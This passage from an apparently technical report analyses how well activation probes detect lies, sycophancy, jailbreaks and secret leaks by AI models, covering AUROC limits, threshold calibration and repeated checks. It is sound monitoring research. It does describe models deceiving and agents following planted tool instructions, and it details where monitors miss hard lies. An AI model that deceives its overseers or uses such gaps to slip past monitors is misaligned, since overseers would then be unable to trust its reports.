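| Sycophancy on new maths questions, logistic with learned weights | 0.861 | 21% | 5% |
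| Deception in role-play, logistic, mean over tokens | 0.706 | 6% | 8% |

Among the top three rows, the AUROC varies by only 0.008 while the measured hit rate nearly doubles. The formula is off by almost 20 points in both directions, so it gives only a rough estimate.

The conversion from AUROC to a hit rate was too optimistic for all five sycophancy probes on maths questions, a subject missing from their training data. One possible reason is that some non-sycophantic answers agree with a user who is right, and these read just like sycophancy. The test set has 500 non-sycophantic answers, so five with very high scores are enough to reach the 1% false-alarm rate.

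Bajwa and Poesio give no hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate for some of their deception tests. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on one of these, but the test has only 54 examples, half of them honest. A single false alarm among the 27 honest answers is a rate of 3.7%. A high AUROC from a small test set may therefore come with no usable information about strict thresholds.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors with thresholds fixed in advance. A monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, where the normal formula predicts 78%. A monitor that predicts refusals had a lower AUROC of 0.935 but caught 72%, close to the predicted 69%. Both monitors combine activations with the visible text. Gao chose thresholds with a safety margin, so the real false-alarm rates may have been below 5%, in which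 case the formula's predictions should be slightly lower.

Gao's most extreme result comes from AI agents that read tool output containing planted instructions. A probe for whether the agent would carry out these instructions had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. However, Gao calculated the AUROC per attempt and set the threshold for groups of ten attempts at the same task, which gives an honest agent ten chances to set off an alarm. The formula doesn't apply here because it requires both figures to be calculated per attempt or both per group.

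### Limits for any ROC curve

Without any assumption about the scores, an AUROC still puts limits on the hit rate. An ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises. If its height at α is β, it is therefore no higher than β to the left of α, and no higher than 1 to the right. The area under it is at most αβ + (1 − α). Solving for β gives

β ≥ (AUROC − 1 + α)/α

In the other direction, the curve is at least β everywhere to the right of α, so the area is at least β(1 − α) and

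β ≤ AUROC/(1 − α)

Both are rearrangements of the limits on AUROC that Sameni (2025) gives in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* for when only one operating point is known. In the paper's example, a hit rate of 0.8 at a false-alarm rate of 0.25 allows any AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. Putting 0.95 into the lower limit for β gives (0.95 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.8, which matches the hit rate in the example.

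At a false-alarm rate (α) of 1%, the lower limit on the hit rate is zero for every AUROC up to 0.99. It rises to 50% at an AUROC of 0.995 and 90% at 0.999. For any AUROC below 1, the lower limit falls to zero when α is small enough.

The limits also help with papers that report a hit rate without its false-alarm rate. Moustafa and colleagues tested a logistic probe on models told to convince a user of something false about themselves. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and caught 99% of those lies at its default threshold. By the upper limit, 1 − α can be at most 0.84/0.99, so the probe must also have flagged at least 15% of the honest statements. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, it would have flagged about 82% of them.

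### Tighter limits for concave curves

Probe B, which scores every lie below the top 5% of honest statements, is a strange detector because its highest scores are a sign of honesty. We can rule out such cases by assuming that the ROC curve is concave, so it never gets steeper from left to right. Gneiting and Vogel prove that this is equivalent to assuming that a higher score never makes a lie less likely. In *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Stein finds tighter limits on the AUROC for curves he calls well-behaved.

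To derive the lower limit on β for a concave curve, let u = 1 − AUROC, the area between the curve and the top of the plot, and let α be at most one half.

1. Draw a straight line that touches the curve at the point (α, β). A concave curve lies on or below this line, so u is at least the area of the triangle between the line, the left edge of the plot and the top.
2. If the line has slope k, the triangle is 1 − β + kα high and α + (1 − β)/k wide. Its area is (1 − β + kα)²/(2k).
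3. This area is smallest when k = (1 − β)/α, where it equals 2α(1 − β). So u ≥ 2α(1 − β), or β ≥ 1 − u/(2α).
4. With that slope, the line meets the left edge at a height of 2β − 1. The curve can't start below zero, and neither can a line that lies above it, so step 3 works only if β is at least 1/2.
5. For a smaller β, the steepest line allowed passes through the origin, and it gives the smallest triangle. The triangle is then 1 high and α/β wide, so u ≥ α/(2β), or β ≥ α/(2u).

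In terms of the AUROC, the result is

β ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/(2α) if 1 − AUROC is at most α

β ≥ α/(2(1 − AUROC)) otherwise

The two formulas agree when 1 − AUROC equals α, where both give 1/2. A probe can reach the limit. Suppose that 90% of lies score above all honest statements, and the rest are spread evenly among the top 2% of honest statements. This loses 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the area, so the AUROC is 0.999. At 1% false alarms, the probe catches the 90% and half of the rest, for a total of 95%, which matches the formula's 1 − 0.001/0.02 = 0.95.

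A concave ROC curve lies on or above the straight lines joining (0, 0), (α, β) and (1, 1). The area under those lines is (β + 1 − α)/2, and the AUROC is at least that large, so β can't exceed 2 × AUROC − 1 + α.

Here are the limits and the equal-spread estimate at 1% false alarms:

| AUROC | Any curve | Concave curve | Normal, equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 to 91% | 5% to 81% | 30% |
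| 0.95 | 0 to 96% | 10% to 91% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0 to 100% | 50% to 99% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 90% to 100% | 95% to 100% | 98% |

Measured ROC curves are usually not concave, and neither are normal curves with unequal spread, which is why the 4% for an AUROC of 0.90 and s = 0.5 falls below the concave minimum of 5%. But whoever runs the probe can get a concave curve by randomising between thresholds, as Gneiting and Vogel explain. For example, keeping half of all flags at random halves both β and α. The best mixtures form a concave curve that lies on or above the original, so its area is at least as large and the concave minimum applies. However, choosing the right mixture requires the measured curve, which requires a set of confirmed lies.

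### The *AgentDecept* probes

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, so Φ⁻¹(0.979) is 2.034 and d is 2.876. Subtracting the threshold of 2.326 for 1% false alarms leaves 0.55, which gives a predicted hit rate of 71%. At 2% false alarms, the threshold is 2.054 and the predicted hit rate is 79%. The benchmark also tests a combined detector, with an AUROC of 0.943, that fires when a probe for falsification, concealment or equivocation crosses its threshold.

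| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsification, measured | Falsification, predicted | Combined, measured | Combined, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 71% | 17.9% | 46% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 79% | 35.9% | 57% |
| 5% | 100% | 89% | 74.4% | 72% |

The test set contains 37 trajectories with falsification and 295 without, so the measured rates for falsification are 7, 21 and 37 out of 37. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from roughly 10% to 34% at the 1% threshold and from 41% to 71% at 2%, but both predictions are still too high.

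Part of the gap could arise because hits are counted per trajectory and false alarms per neutral turn. *AgentDecept* doesn't state the unit for the AUROC, but it scores a trajectory by its highest-scoring token and lists the positives and negatives beside the AUROC, so the AUROC probably compares whole trajectories. If so, the false-alarm rates belong to a different ROC curve, and there is no reason to expect the normal formula to work.

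On the natural reading, however, a trajectory AUROC of 0.979 and a hit rate of 18.9% are compatible only if the 1% threshold flags at most 2.6% of honest trajectories, by the limit for any curve. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns, and 16 independent 1% chances of a false alarm would flag about 15% of honest trajectories. So either the false alarms are concentrated in very few trajectories, or the thresholds and the AUROC come from different honest data.

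The figures would also fit a single curve with one unit for false alarms. Any curve through the three measured falsification points has an AUROC between 0.969 and 0.988, and joining the points with straight lines gives 0.978. A normal model in which the scores for lies are about a quarter as spread out as the honest scores (s = 0.26) reproduces the hit rates at 1% and 2%, gives an AUROC of 0.979 and predicts a 96% hit rate at the 5% threshold. Unequal spread alone could therefore explain the low hit rates, but this doesn't settle which unit the paper used, since any curve through those points would have a similar AUROC.

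If the figures are read as points on a single curve, 18.9% is below the 24% minimum for a concave curve at 1% false alarms, so randomising should help. Using the 2% threshold and keeping a random half of the flags would give 1% false alarms per turn and catch at least 28% of the falsifying trajectories.

Whichever reading is right, these hit rates don't measure how well a probe would detect lies from the lying model's own activations. Gemini models wrote the transcripts, but the probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed the same text. GLM's activations may not reflect that a report is false, even if those of the Gemini model that wrote it did. In an economic model, flagging a lie this way would still count as detection, because q is only the chance that a lie gets flagged.

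The labels also differ from lies in the games. An AI judge marked a report as falsification if the execution record contradicted a claim in the report. For concealment and equivocation, the judge also had to cite evidence that the agent already knew the relevant fact. It didn't have to do this for falsification, so some of the 37 cases may be claims that the agent hadn't checked.

### Which figure to use

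If a paper reports an operating point, the detection probability should come from its hit rate, stated with the false-alarm rate, the unit for each rate and the number of lies tested. A hit rate of 57% at 2% false alarms is better evidence than an AUROC of 0.979, provided the threshold keeps its false-alarm rate on new honest data. If the reported false-alarm rate is higher than the one wanted, keeping a random fraction of the flags lowers both rates in proportion. For example, a probe that catches 80% of lies at 5% false alarms can catch 16% at 1% by keeping one flag in five. A stricter threshold may do better, but a single operating point isn't enough to tell by how much.

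If a paper gives no operating point but plots the ROC curve, the hit rate is the curve's height at the chosen false-alarm rate. On a linear axis, 1% is a hundredth of the width, so the reading will be rough unless the axis is logarithmic. Some papers instead give the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate α, divided by α. This is the average hit rate between 0 and α, and since the curve never falls, the hit rate at α is at least that high.

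When only an AUROC is available, the hit rate is best given as a range. For an AUROC of 0.95 at 1% false alarms, the hit rate is between 10% and 91% if the curve is concave and anywhere up to 96% if it is not. The estimate is 50% if scores are normally distributed with equal spread for both classes. This probe is therefore unsuitable for a game that needs a hit rate above 96%. If the game needs 60%, the AUROC isn't enough to tell whether the probe is suitable, and someone has to run it on confirmed lies at a fixed threshold.

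## Setting the threshold on honest data and checking it

A hit rate can stand in for q only if the false-alarm rate reported with it holds on new data. If the threshold is set so that k of n honest answers score above it, the false-alarm rate on those answers is k/n. With 200 honest answers and a target of 1%, k is 2 and the threshold is the third-highest score.

If a probe flags whole answers, its threshold has to come from ranking the scores of whole honest answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 with a hit rate of 96% at 1% false alarms. That probe scores an answer by its average over tokens, but the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single-token scores, pooled across all the honest answers. If 1% of tokens exceed a threshold, the share of answers whose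 average exceeds it can differ from 1%. When Cooney and colleagues ranked whole answers instead, the hit rate on lies told in role-play fell to 73.2%.

### How many honest answers are enough

Suppose a researcher fixes the threshold, then runs the probe on n new honest answers and gets no alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is α, the chance of this is (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 1%, that chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so supporting a rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 honest answers without an alarm. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995.

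Bajwa and Poesio require at least 100 honest examples before they report a hit rate at 1% false alarms. That is enough to set the threshold but not to confirm it, since a probe that flags none of 100 honest answers could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%.

If the threshold was fixed beforehand, two alarms in 200 honest answers give a 95% confidence interval of 0.12% to 3.6% for the true false-positive rate. If the threshold was set on the same 200 answers to produce two alarms, that count is not evidence about the true rate. For a threshold set to give k alarms in n answers, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, here 3 and 198, provided the answers are independent and no scores tie. The true rate then averages 3/201, or 1.5%, and exceeds the 1% target 68% of the time.

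| Honest answers | Alarms allowed | Average true rate | 95% range | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.8% | 58% |
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 0.01% to 1.2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.0% | 3% |

Anyone who wants to promise a false-alarm rate below 1% from 1,000 honest answers should therefore allow four false alarms, not ten. The stricter threshold lowers the hit rate. With an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores of equal spread in both classes, the hit rate is 50% at a true false-alarm rate of 1%, about 40% at 0.5%, and about 35% at 0.33%.

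All these figures assume independent answers. Ten answers to the same prompt, or sixteen turns of one conversation, tend to score alike, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers.

### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

More data from the same source shrinks the sampling error, but it doesn't help if the probe is later used on a different kind of honest data. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much this matters for jailbreak detectors. They tested four detectors that read a model's internals, and one that only measures how unusual the text is, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold for 5% false alarms twice, once on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, and once on about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed. They then counted false alarms on 500 other ToxicChat prompts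 and 500 prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations, and counted hits on twelve families of attack.

One of the detectors is a logistic regression on activations, the same kind of probe that researchers use for lies. These are its results:

| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False alarms on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | False alarms on ToxicChat, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
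|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

The threshold set on curated data produced two and a half to five times the target rate of false alarms. It also made the probe look much better at catching attacks, because it was too low and flagged more prompts of every kind. With thresholds set on real prompts at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught between 19% and 42% of attacks, depending on the model.

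A threshold set on only 200 prompts will often miss its target by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would push the actual false-positive rate above about 9% only one time in twenty. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded that rate. They also set thresholds for one detector on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set. These thresholds gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly ones, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. For the probe, a plausible reason is that its training data included other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. A threshold set on data that resemble the training data will then be too low for other prompts.

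A threshold set on a different dataset can also be too strict. On Mistral, a detector called HiddenDetect had a false-alarm rate of only 2.6% on ToxicChat when its threshold was set on Dolly. It caught 3.7% of attacks at that threshold, but would have caught 9.4% with the threshold set on ToxicChat.

To estimate uncertainty, Tehabsim and colleagues used 2,000 bootstrap resamples, each time drawing prompts from the data with replacement and recalculating the rates. The spread of the results helps to separate attacks that a detector reliably misses from attacks whose detection rate depends on the exact threshold. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts. On Llama-3 it consistently missed attacks that add a certain kind of suffix, catching only 0.2% of them. On Llama-2 it caught 11.4% of them at a delivered false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. An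 ordinary 95% interval around 5.4%, measured on 500 prompts, runs from 3.7% to 7.7%, so 500 honest prompts are too few to distinguish these two operating points. Bootstrap intervals also don't account for kinds of attack that are missing from the test.

None of these percentages apply to lie detectors, because a jailbreak detector reads the user's prompt while a lie probe reads the model's answer, and lies may be distributed over the scores quite differently from attacks. The method of setting the threshold does carry over. It uses only honest scores, and it fails in the same way whenever those scores shift. Lie probes have shown this problem too. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) saw false alarms above 30% after moving probes from one dataset to another.

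### Which honest answers make a fair control

Researchers often set a lie probe's threshold on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with ordinary answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses 1,000 Alpaca samples for this, and Cooney and colleagues calibrate their probes to a 1% false-positive rate on Alpaca. Such a threshold controls how often the probe flags ordinary chat. In the economic models, however, an honest sender has the same reasons to lie as a dishonest one and tells the truth anyway, so α should be the rate at which the probe flags true statements made under that temptation.

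The two rates can differ widely. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a model was told to stress Boeing's commitment to safety when answering an airline executive's questions, even if that meant leaving things out. It answered truthfully, but a standard deception probe flagged the answer. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports larger numbers. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. When told to lie, the models may have given the correct answer anyway in 29% to 41% of cases. Probes separated these correct answers from the honest group with an AUROC of 0.999 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.998 on the 27-billion one, about the same as for real lies. At these AUROCs, any ROC curve implies that a threshold flagging 1% of the honest group would flag roughly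 80% or more of these correct answers. Kumar notes that the probe may be picking up an intention to deceive, or just the type of prompt. In either case, the flag would count as a false alarm in Min and Ederer's game, because the message is true.

A fair control therefore keeps the pressure and the topic the same and changes only whether the model lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built one from multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and sampled each hinted question up to 16 times. This gave them honest and deceptive answers to the same question under the same hint, for 197 to 601 questions per model. In another test, two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. A probe whose threshold was set on data like its training set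 caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones. For some of their tests on agents, however, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold on the honest steps of the test itself. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 1%, so those tests measure only the hit rate.

Cooney and colleagues use control questions in the same format as the questions that prompt a lie. They trained a model to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The control questions ask whether it knows the user's age or hair colour, and an honest model also says no to those. On models like this one, the Goldowsky-Dill probe with its Alpaca threshold had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of β and 1 − α, so 0.52 means that the hit rate was only 4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. The threshold could be strict,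 since normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of 0.54 at a 1% false-alarm rate, or it could be so low that the probe flags nearly everything. Distinguishing these cases requires the two separate rates.

*AgentDecept* pairs its tasks with versions that have the same goal but no pressure. Honest runs of these versions match the deceptive runs in topic but lack the temptation to deceive. Honest runs under pressure are a better control. They are also easy to find, because even the most deceptive of the nine models deceived in only a quarter of the pressured runs that the judge could classify.

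Supposedly honest answers taken from real conversations may include lies that nobody has noticed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such answers are lies, and the probe scores all 20 above every honest answer. A threshold set to allow ten alarms would then miss half of the lies, even though a lower threshold would catch all 20 without a false alarm.

We can't estimate the hit rate from honest data, however good the control is. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite, then trained probes to read the true bit using only the conversations with allies. Two such probes for the same Llama model were right about every held-out ally conversation, but on the same set of rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

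### Reading a score as a probability

Anyone who wants to read a score as the probability of a lie can check with a reliability curve whether the scores match observed frequencies. Sort labelled answers into bins by score, and plot the share of lies in each bin against the bin's average score. If the probe is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. As *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains, points above the diagonal mean that the scores are too low, and points below it mean that they are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

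ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |f_b − s_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, f_b the share of them that are lies and s_b their average score.

An invented probe gives only three scores and is perfectly calibrated on a test set of 1,000 answers, half of them lies. It then runs on 10,000 answers, of which 1% are lies, and nothing else changes.

| Score | Test set: lies among answers | Share of lies | In use: lies among answers | Share of lies |
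|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 of 400 | 10% | 8 of 7,136 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 100 of 200 | 50% | 20 of 2,000 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 360 of 400 | 90% | 72 of 864 | 8.3% |

The ECE goes from 0 to 0.24, and a score of 0.9 now means a one-in-twelve chance of a lie. A threshold of 0.7 still gives a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. Statisticians call this kind of change in class frequencies label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier used where the disease is more or less common. Label shift matters a great deal for lie probes because the share of lies in a test set is usually a design choice. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, test on sets that are half positive and half negative.

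If someone knows the new share of lies, π, the repair is simple. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds behind every score by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the old share. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and going from half lies to 1% lies multiplies them by 1/99. The new odds are 1 to 11, or 8.3%, which matches the table. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows simulated reliability curves returning almost to the diagonal after a correction of this kind. The probability of a lie after a flag depends on π in the same way.

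The old share has to be the one that the scores reflect, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out, and this may not be the share in the training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim train some probes on a handful of positive examples and hundreds of negative ones, but their linear probes give both classes equal weight, so the raw scores behave as if half the examples were positive. Some methods estimate π from unlabelled scores, but they assume that lies and honest answers keep the same score distributions. If honest answers start scoring higher, the estimated share of lies will rise.

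Correcting for the share of lies cannot repair scores that have changed within each class. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) reports an ECE of at most 0.09 on every dataset where its detector had an AUROC of 0.94 or more, and between 0.18 and 0.37 where the AUROC was below 0.88. A change in the share of lies does not affect AUROC, so a lower AUROC alongside a higher ECE points to a different problem. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe that estimates whether a model's forecast is right had an ECE of 0.044 on familiar questions, and 0.064 and 0.140 on questions from two new sources.

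Estimating the ECE takes a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated probe gives ten answers a score of 0.5, the share of lies among them will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average, and this difference adds to the ECE. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* attributes the poor curve on one of its datasets to small bins. A detector that barely beats guessing can also have a low ECE. One method in *HalluScan* (2026) for detecting made-up answers had an ECE of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.527.

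### Checks for each failure

One check needs no labels. The share of all answers that a probe flags is πβ + (1 − π)α, so α is at most that share divided by 1 − π. If the probe flags 1.2% of answers in use, and at least nine in ten answers are honest, α is at most 1.3%. This limit applies to the average over all honest answers, so the false-positive rate under pressure may still be much higher. The other checks need answers confirmed as honest, and the last three also need confirmed lies.

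| Possible failure | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Too few honest answers | Run the fixed threshold on honest answers that played no part in setting it, and calculate the upper 95% limit | The limit is above the promised rate |
| Ranking over the wrong unit | Count whole answers flagged in the set that fixed the threshold | The share differs from k/n |
| Different honest data in use | Compare false alarms on a sample from the new setting with the rate on the original data | The gap is larger than two samples of that size would produce by chance |
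| A probe that reacts to pressure or topic | Measure α separately for honest answers with and without the pressure, and for each topic | α is much higher under pressure or on some topics |
| Unnoticed lies in the honest set | Read the highest-scoring answers before fixing the threshold | Some of them are lies |
| A threshold that is too strict or too loose for these lies | Report β and α separately at the fixed threshold | Both are near 0 or both are near 1 |
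| A changed share of lies | Redraw the reliability curve after correcting the odds | The curve was off the diagonal and returns to it |
| Changed scores within a class | Redraw the corrected curve and recalculate the AUROC on new labelled data | The curve stays off the diagonal, or the AUROC has moved |

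## From a rate per response to a rate per lie

The sender in the economic models makes one statement, but a language model's answer often contains several claims, and a conversation may repeat the same lie over many turns. A hit rate per answer or per conversation must therefore be converted to a rate per lie before it can be used as q.

### Pooling the scores in one answer

Besides the mean and the maximum of the token scores, researchers use the maximum of rolling means, which is the highest average score over any short run of neighbouring tokens. They also use attention pooling, which learns during training which tokens to weight most heavily.

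A simple example shows how the choice affects both error rates. Suppose token scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for ordinary tokens and 2 for the five tokens that state a lie. In a 20-token answer, the lie raises the mean score by 5 × 2/20 = 0.5, which is more than twice the mean's standard deviation (1/√20, or 0.22). In a 200-token answer, it raises the mean by only 0.05, which is less than the mean's standard deviation of 0.07.

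| Answer length | Threshold set for 1% false alarms on | Mean: false alarms | Mean: lies caught | Maximum: false alarms | Maximum: lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 20-token answers | 1% | 46% | 1% | 41% |
| 200 tokens | 20-token answers | 0% | 0% | 10% | 46% |
| 200 tokens | 200-token answers | 1% | 5% | 1% | 15% |

As answers get longer with the threshold unchanged, the rates at which the mean score flags lies and honest answers both fall towards zero, because the extra tokens dilute the lie and smooth out the noise. The maximum score flags more of both, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. Resetting the threshold corrects the false-positive rate, but both methods then catch fewer lies than they did in short answers. Real token scores are correlated, so the actual changes will be smaller or slower.

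Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests show the same pattern on real prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chose thresholds on short prompts and then applied them to very long ones, of which the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe caught under 1% of the attacks, with 0.5% false alarms. A linear probe that used the maximum of a moving average caught 98%, with 13.6% false alarms. A more elaborate probe, which takes the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens, caught 97% with 1.2% false alarms.

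The best method also depends on where the evidence appears in the text. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last word. On new maths questions, their best probe used only the last token and had an AUROC of 0.879, while the two probes that used the mean came last. For high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread through the text, a logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.774 with the mean and about 0.69 with the last token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that the maximum did relatively well only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few words determined the label.

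The receiver learns less from a flag on a whole answer than from a flag in the games, whatever the pooling method. If an answer makes ten claims and the probe has no false alarms, a flag means that at least one claim is false, but doesn't show which. The sender can hide a lie among true claims, and the receiver has to distrust all ten or check them one by one.

### Repeated checks

Conversations are often pooled by the maximum too, so that one flagged turn flags the whole conversation. If a sender repeats a lie n times and each check is independent with hit rate β, the chance that at least one check catches it is

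1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

An honest sender who makes n true statements sets off at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

| Checks | Repeated lie caught, β = 30% | Honest conversation flagged, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 83% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 18% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 39% |

Both columns have to use the same unit before anyone compares them with a game. *AgentDecept* reports hits per trajectory but false alarms per turn, so its figures can't be used for that comparison as they stand.

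Checking every turn of a conversation helps catch a lie that the sender has to keep up, but it makes a lie told once harder to catch. Suppose an operator accepts false alarms in 1% of 50-turn conversations. If the checks are independent, the false-alarm rate per turn must be about 0.02%. Take a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 whose scores for lies and honest responses are normally distributed with equal spread. It catches half of all lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 11% at 0.02%. The detection probability is therefore about 11% for a sender who lies on a single turn and 99.7% for one who repeats the lie on all 50.

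These figures assume that false alarms on different checks are independent. Gao points out that without this assumption, the false-alarm rate over n checks can be anywhere from p, the rate per check, to the smaller of np and 1. For 1% per turn over 50 turns, that range is 1% to 50%. The rate is 1% when all the false alarms fall in the same 1% of conversations.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured this clustering in a test about leaking secrets, not lying. One AI agent presses a second for up to 20 rounds to reveal something the second agent's operator has told it never to share, such as an access token. A probe reads the second agent's activations before each model call produces any output. With the threshold set to flag 5% of calls in harmless runs, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls by Qwen3-32B, or 82%.

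Runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. With a 5% false-positive rate per call and independent errors, 69% of these runs would have at least one alarm. The actual figure was 59%, about what 17 independent checks would produce, so the clustering of false alarms helped only a little. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one in twenty of these runs had an alarm, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking runs, or 26%. Raghav chose that threshold on the test runs themselves. A threshold chosen on the training runs flagged 29% of the runs without a leak, so an operator would need separate honest runs to set the threshold.

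### Lies that the probe keeps missing

Misses cluster as well, because some lies are harder to detect than others. Suppose a probe catches half of all lies 95% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. Its average hit rate is 55%. Putting 55% into the formula suggests that five checks catch 1 − 0.45⁵, or 98%, of lies. The correct calculation applies the formula to each half separately and then takes the average:

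½ × (1 − 0.05⁵) + ½ × (1 − 0.85⁵) = 78%

| Checks | Easy lies caught | Hard lies caught | All lies caught | Prediction from the 55% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 15% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 28% | 64% | 80% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 56% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% | 99.97% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 96% | 98% | almost 100% |

A prediction based on the average hit rate is too high whenever hit rates differ between lies. Each extra check adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, so repetition adds almost nothing for easily detected lies, and their high hit rates can't offset the low rates of the hard ones. For the same reason, when honest conversations differ in how often they set off the probe, there are fewer false alarms than the formula predicts.

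Even 78% is optimistic, because it assumes that five checks of the same hard lie are independent. A model that repeats a sentence in the same context may produce nearly the same activations each time. If every later check gave the same result as the first, five checks would catch only 55% of lies.

Two checks per lie are enough to reveal the problem. If a lie's hit rate stays the same and the checks are otherwise independent, the share of lies that escape both is

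(1 − average β)² + the variance of β between lies

In the example, each hit rate is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance is 0.16. The share of lies that escape both checks is 0.2025 + 0.16, or 36%, instead of the 20% that independence implies. A researcher can have a model tell each lie in two wordings and measure the share of lies that the probe misses both times. If that share is well above the square of the single-check miss rate, repeated checks will catch fewer lies than the simple formula gives.

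### How much detection varies between kinds of lie

*Beyond Liars' Bench*, published in July 2026, tested the same probes on four kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes of several designs on labelled honest and deceptive answers, including 1,000 examples from DolusChat. They tested the probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, at layers one fifth and two thirds of the way through.

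In the four tests, the model claims something false about itself (such as being human), denies knowing the user's gender, contradicts its earlier belief on a hazardous multiple-choice question, or denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

The table gives the results for the logistic probe at the deeper layer. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, so the fourth column shows the lowest rate consistent with the AUROC and β, calculated from the earlier limit, β ≤ AUROC/(1 − α).

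| Lie | AUROC | Lies caught | Lowest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.84 | 99% | 15% |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong choice on a hazardous question | 0.31 | 76% | 59% |
| Denies hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |

The simple average of the four hit rates is 46%, which isn't close to any of them. The 76% also greatly overstates how well the probe separates lies from honest answers, since it must have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers in that test. At the shallower layer, the probe caught 96% of the lies in that test with an AUROC of 0.64, but it still caught only 8% of the gender denials and 1% of the denials of hazardous knowledge.

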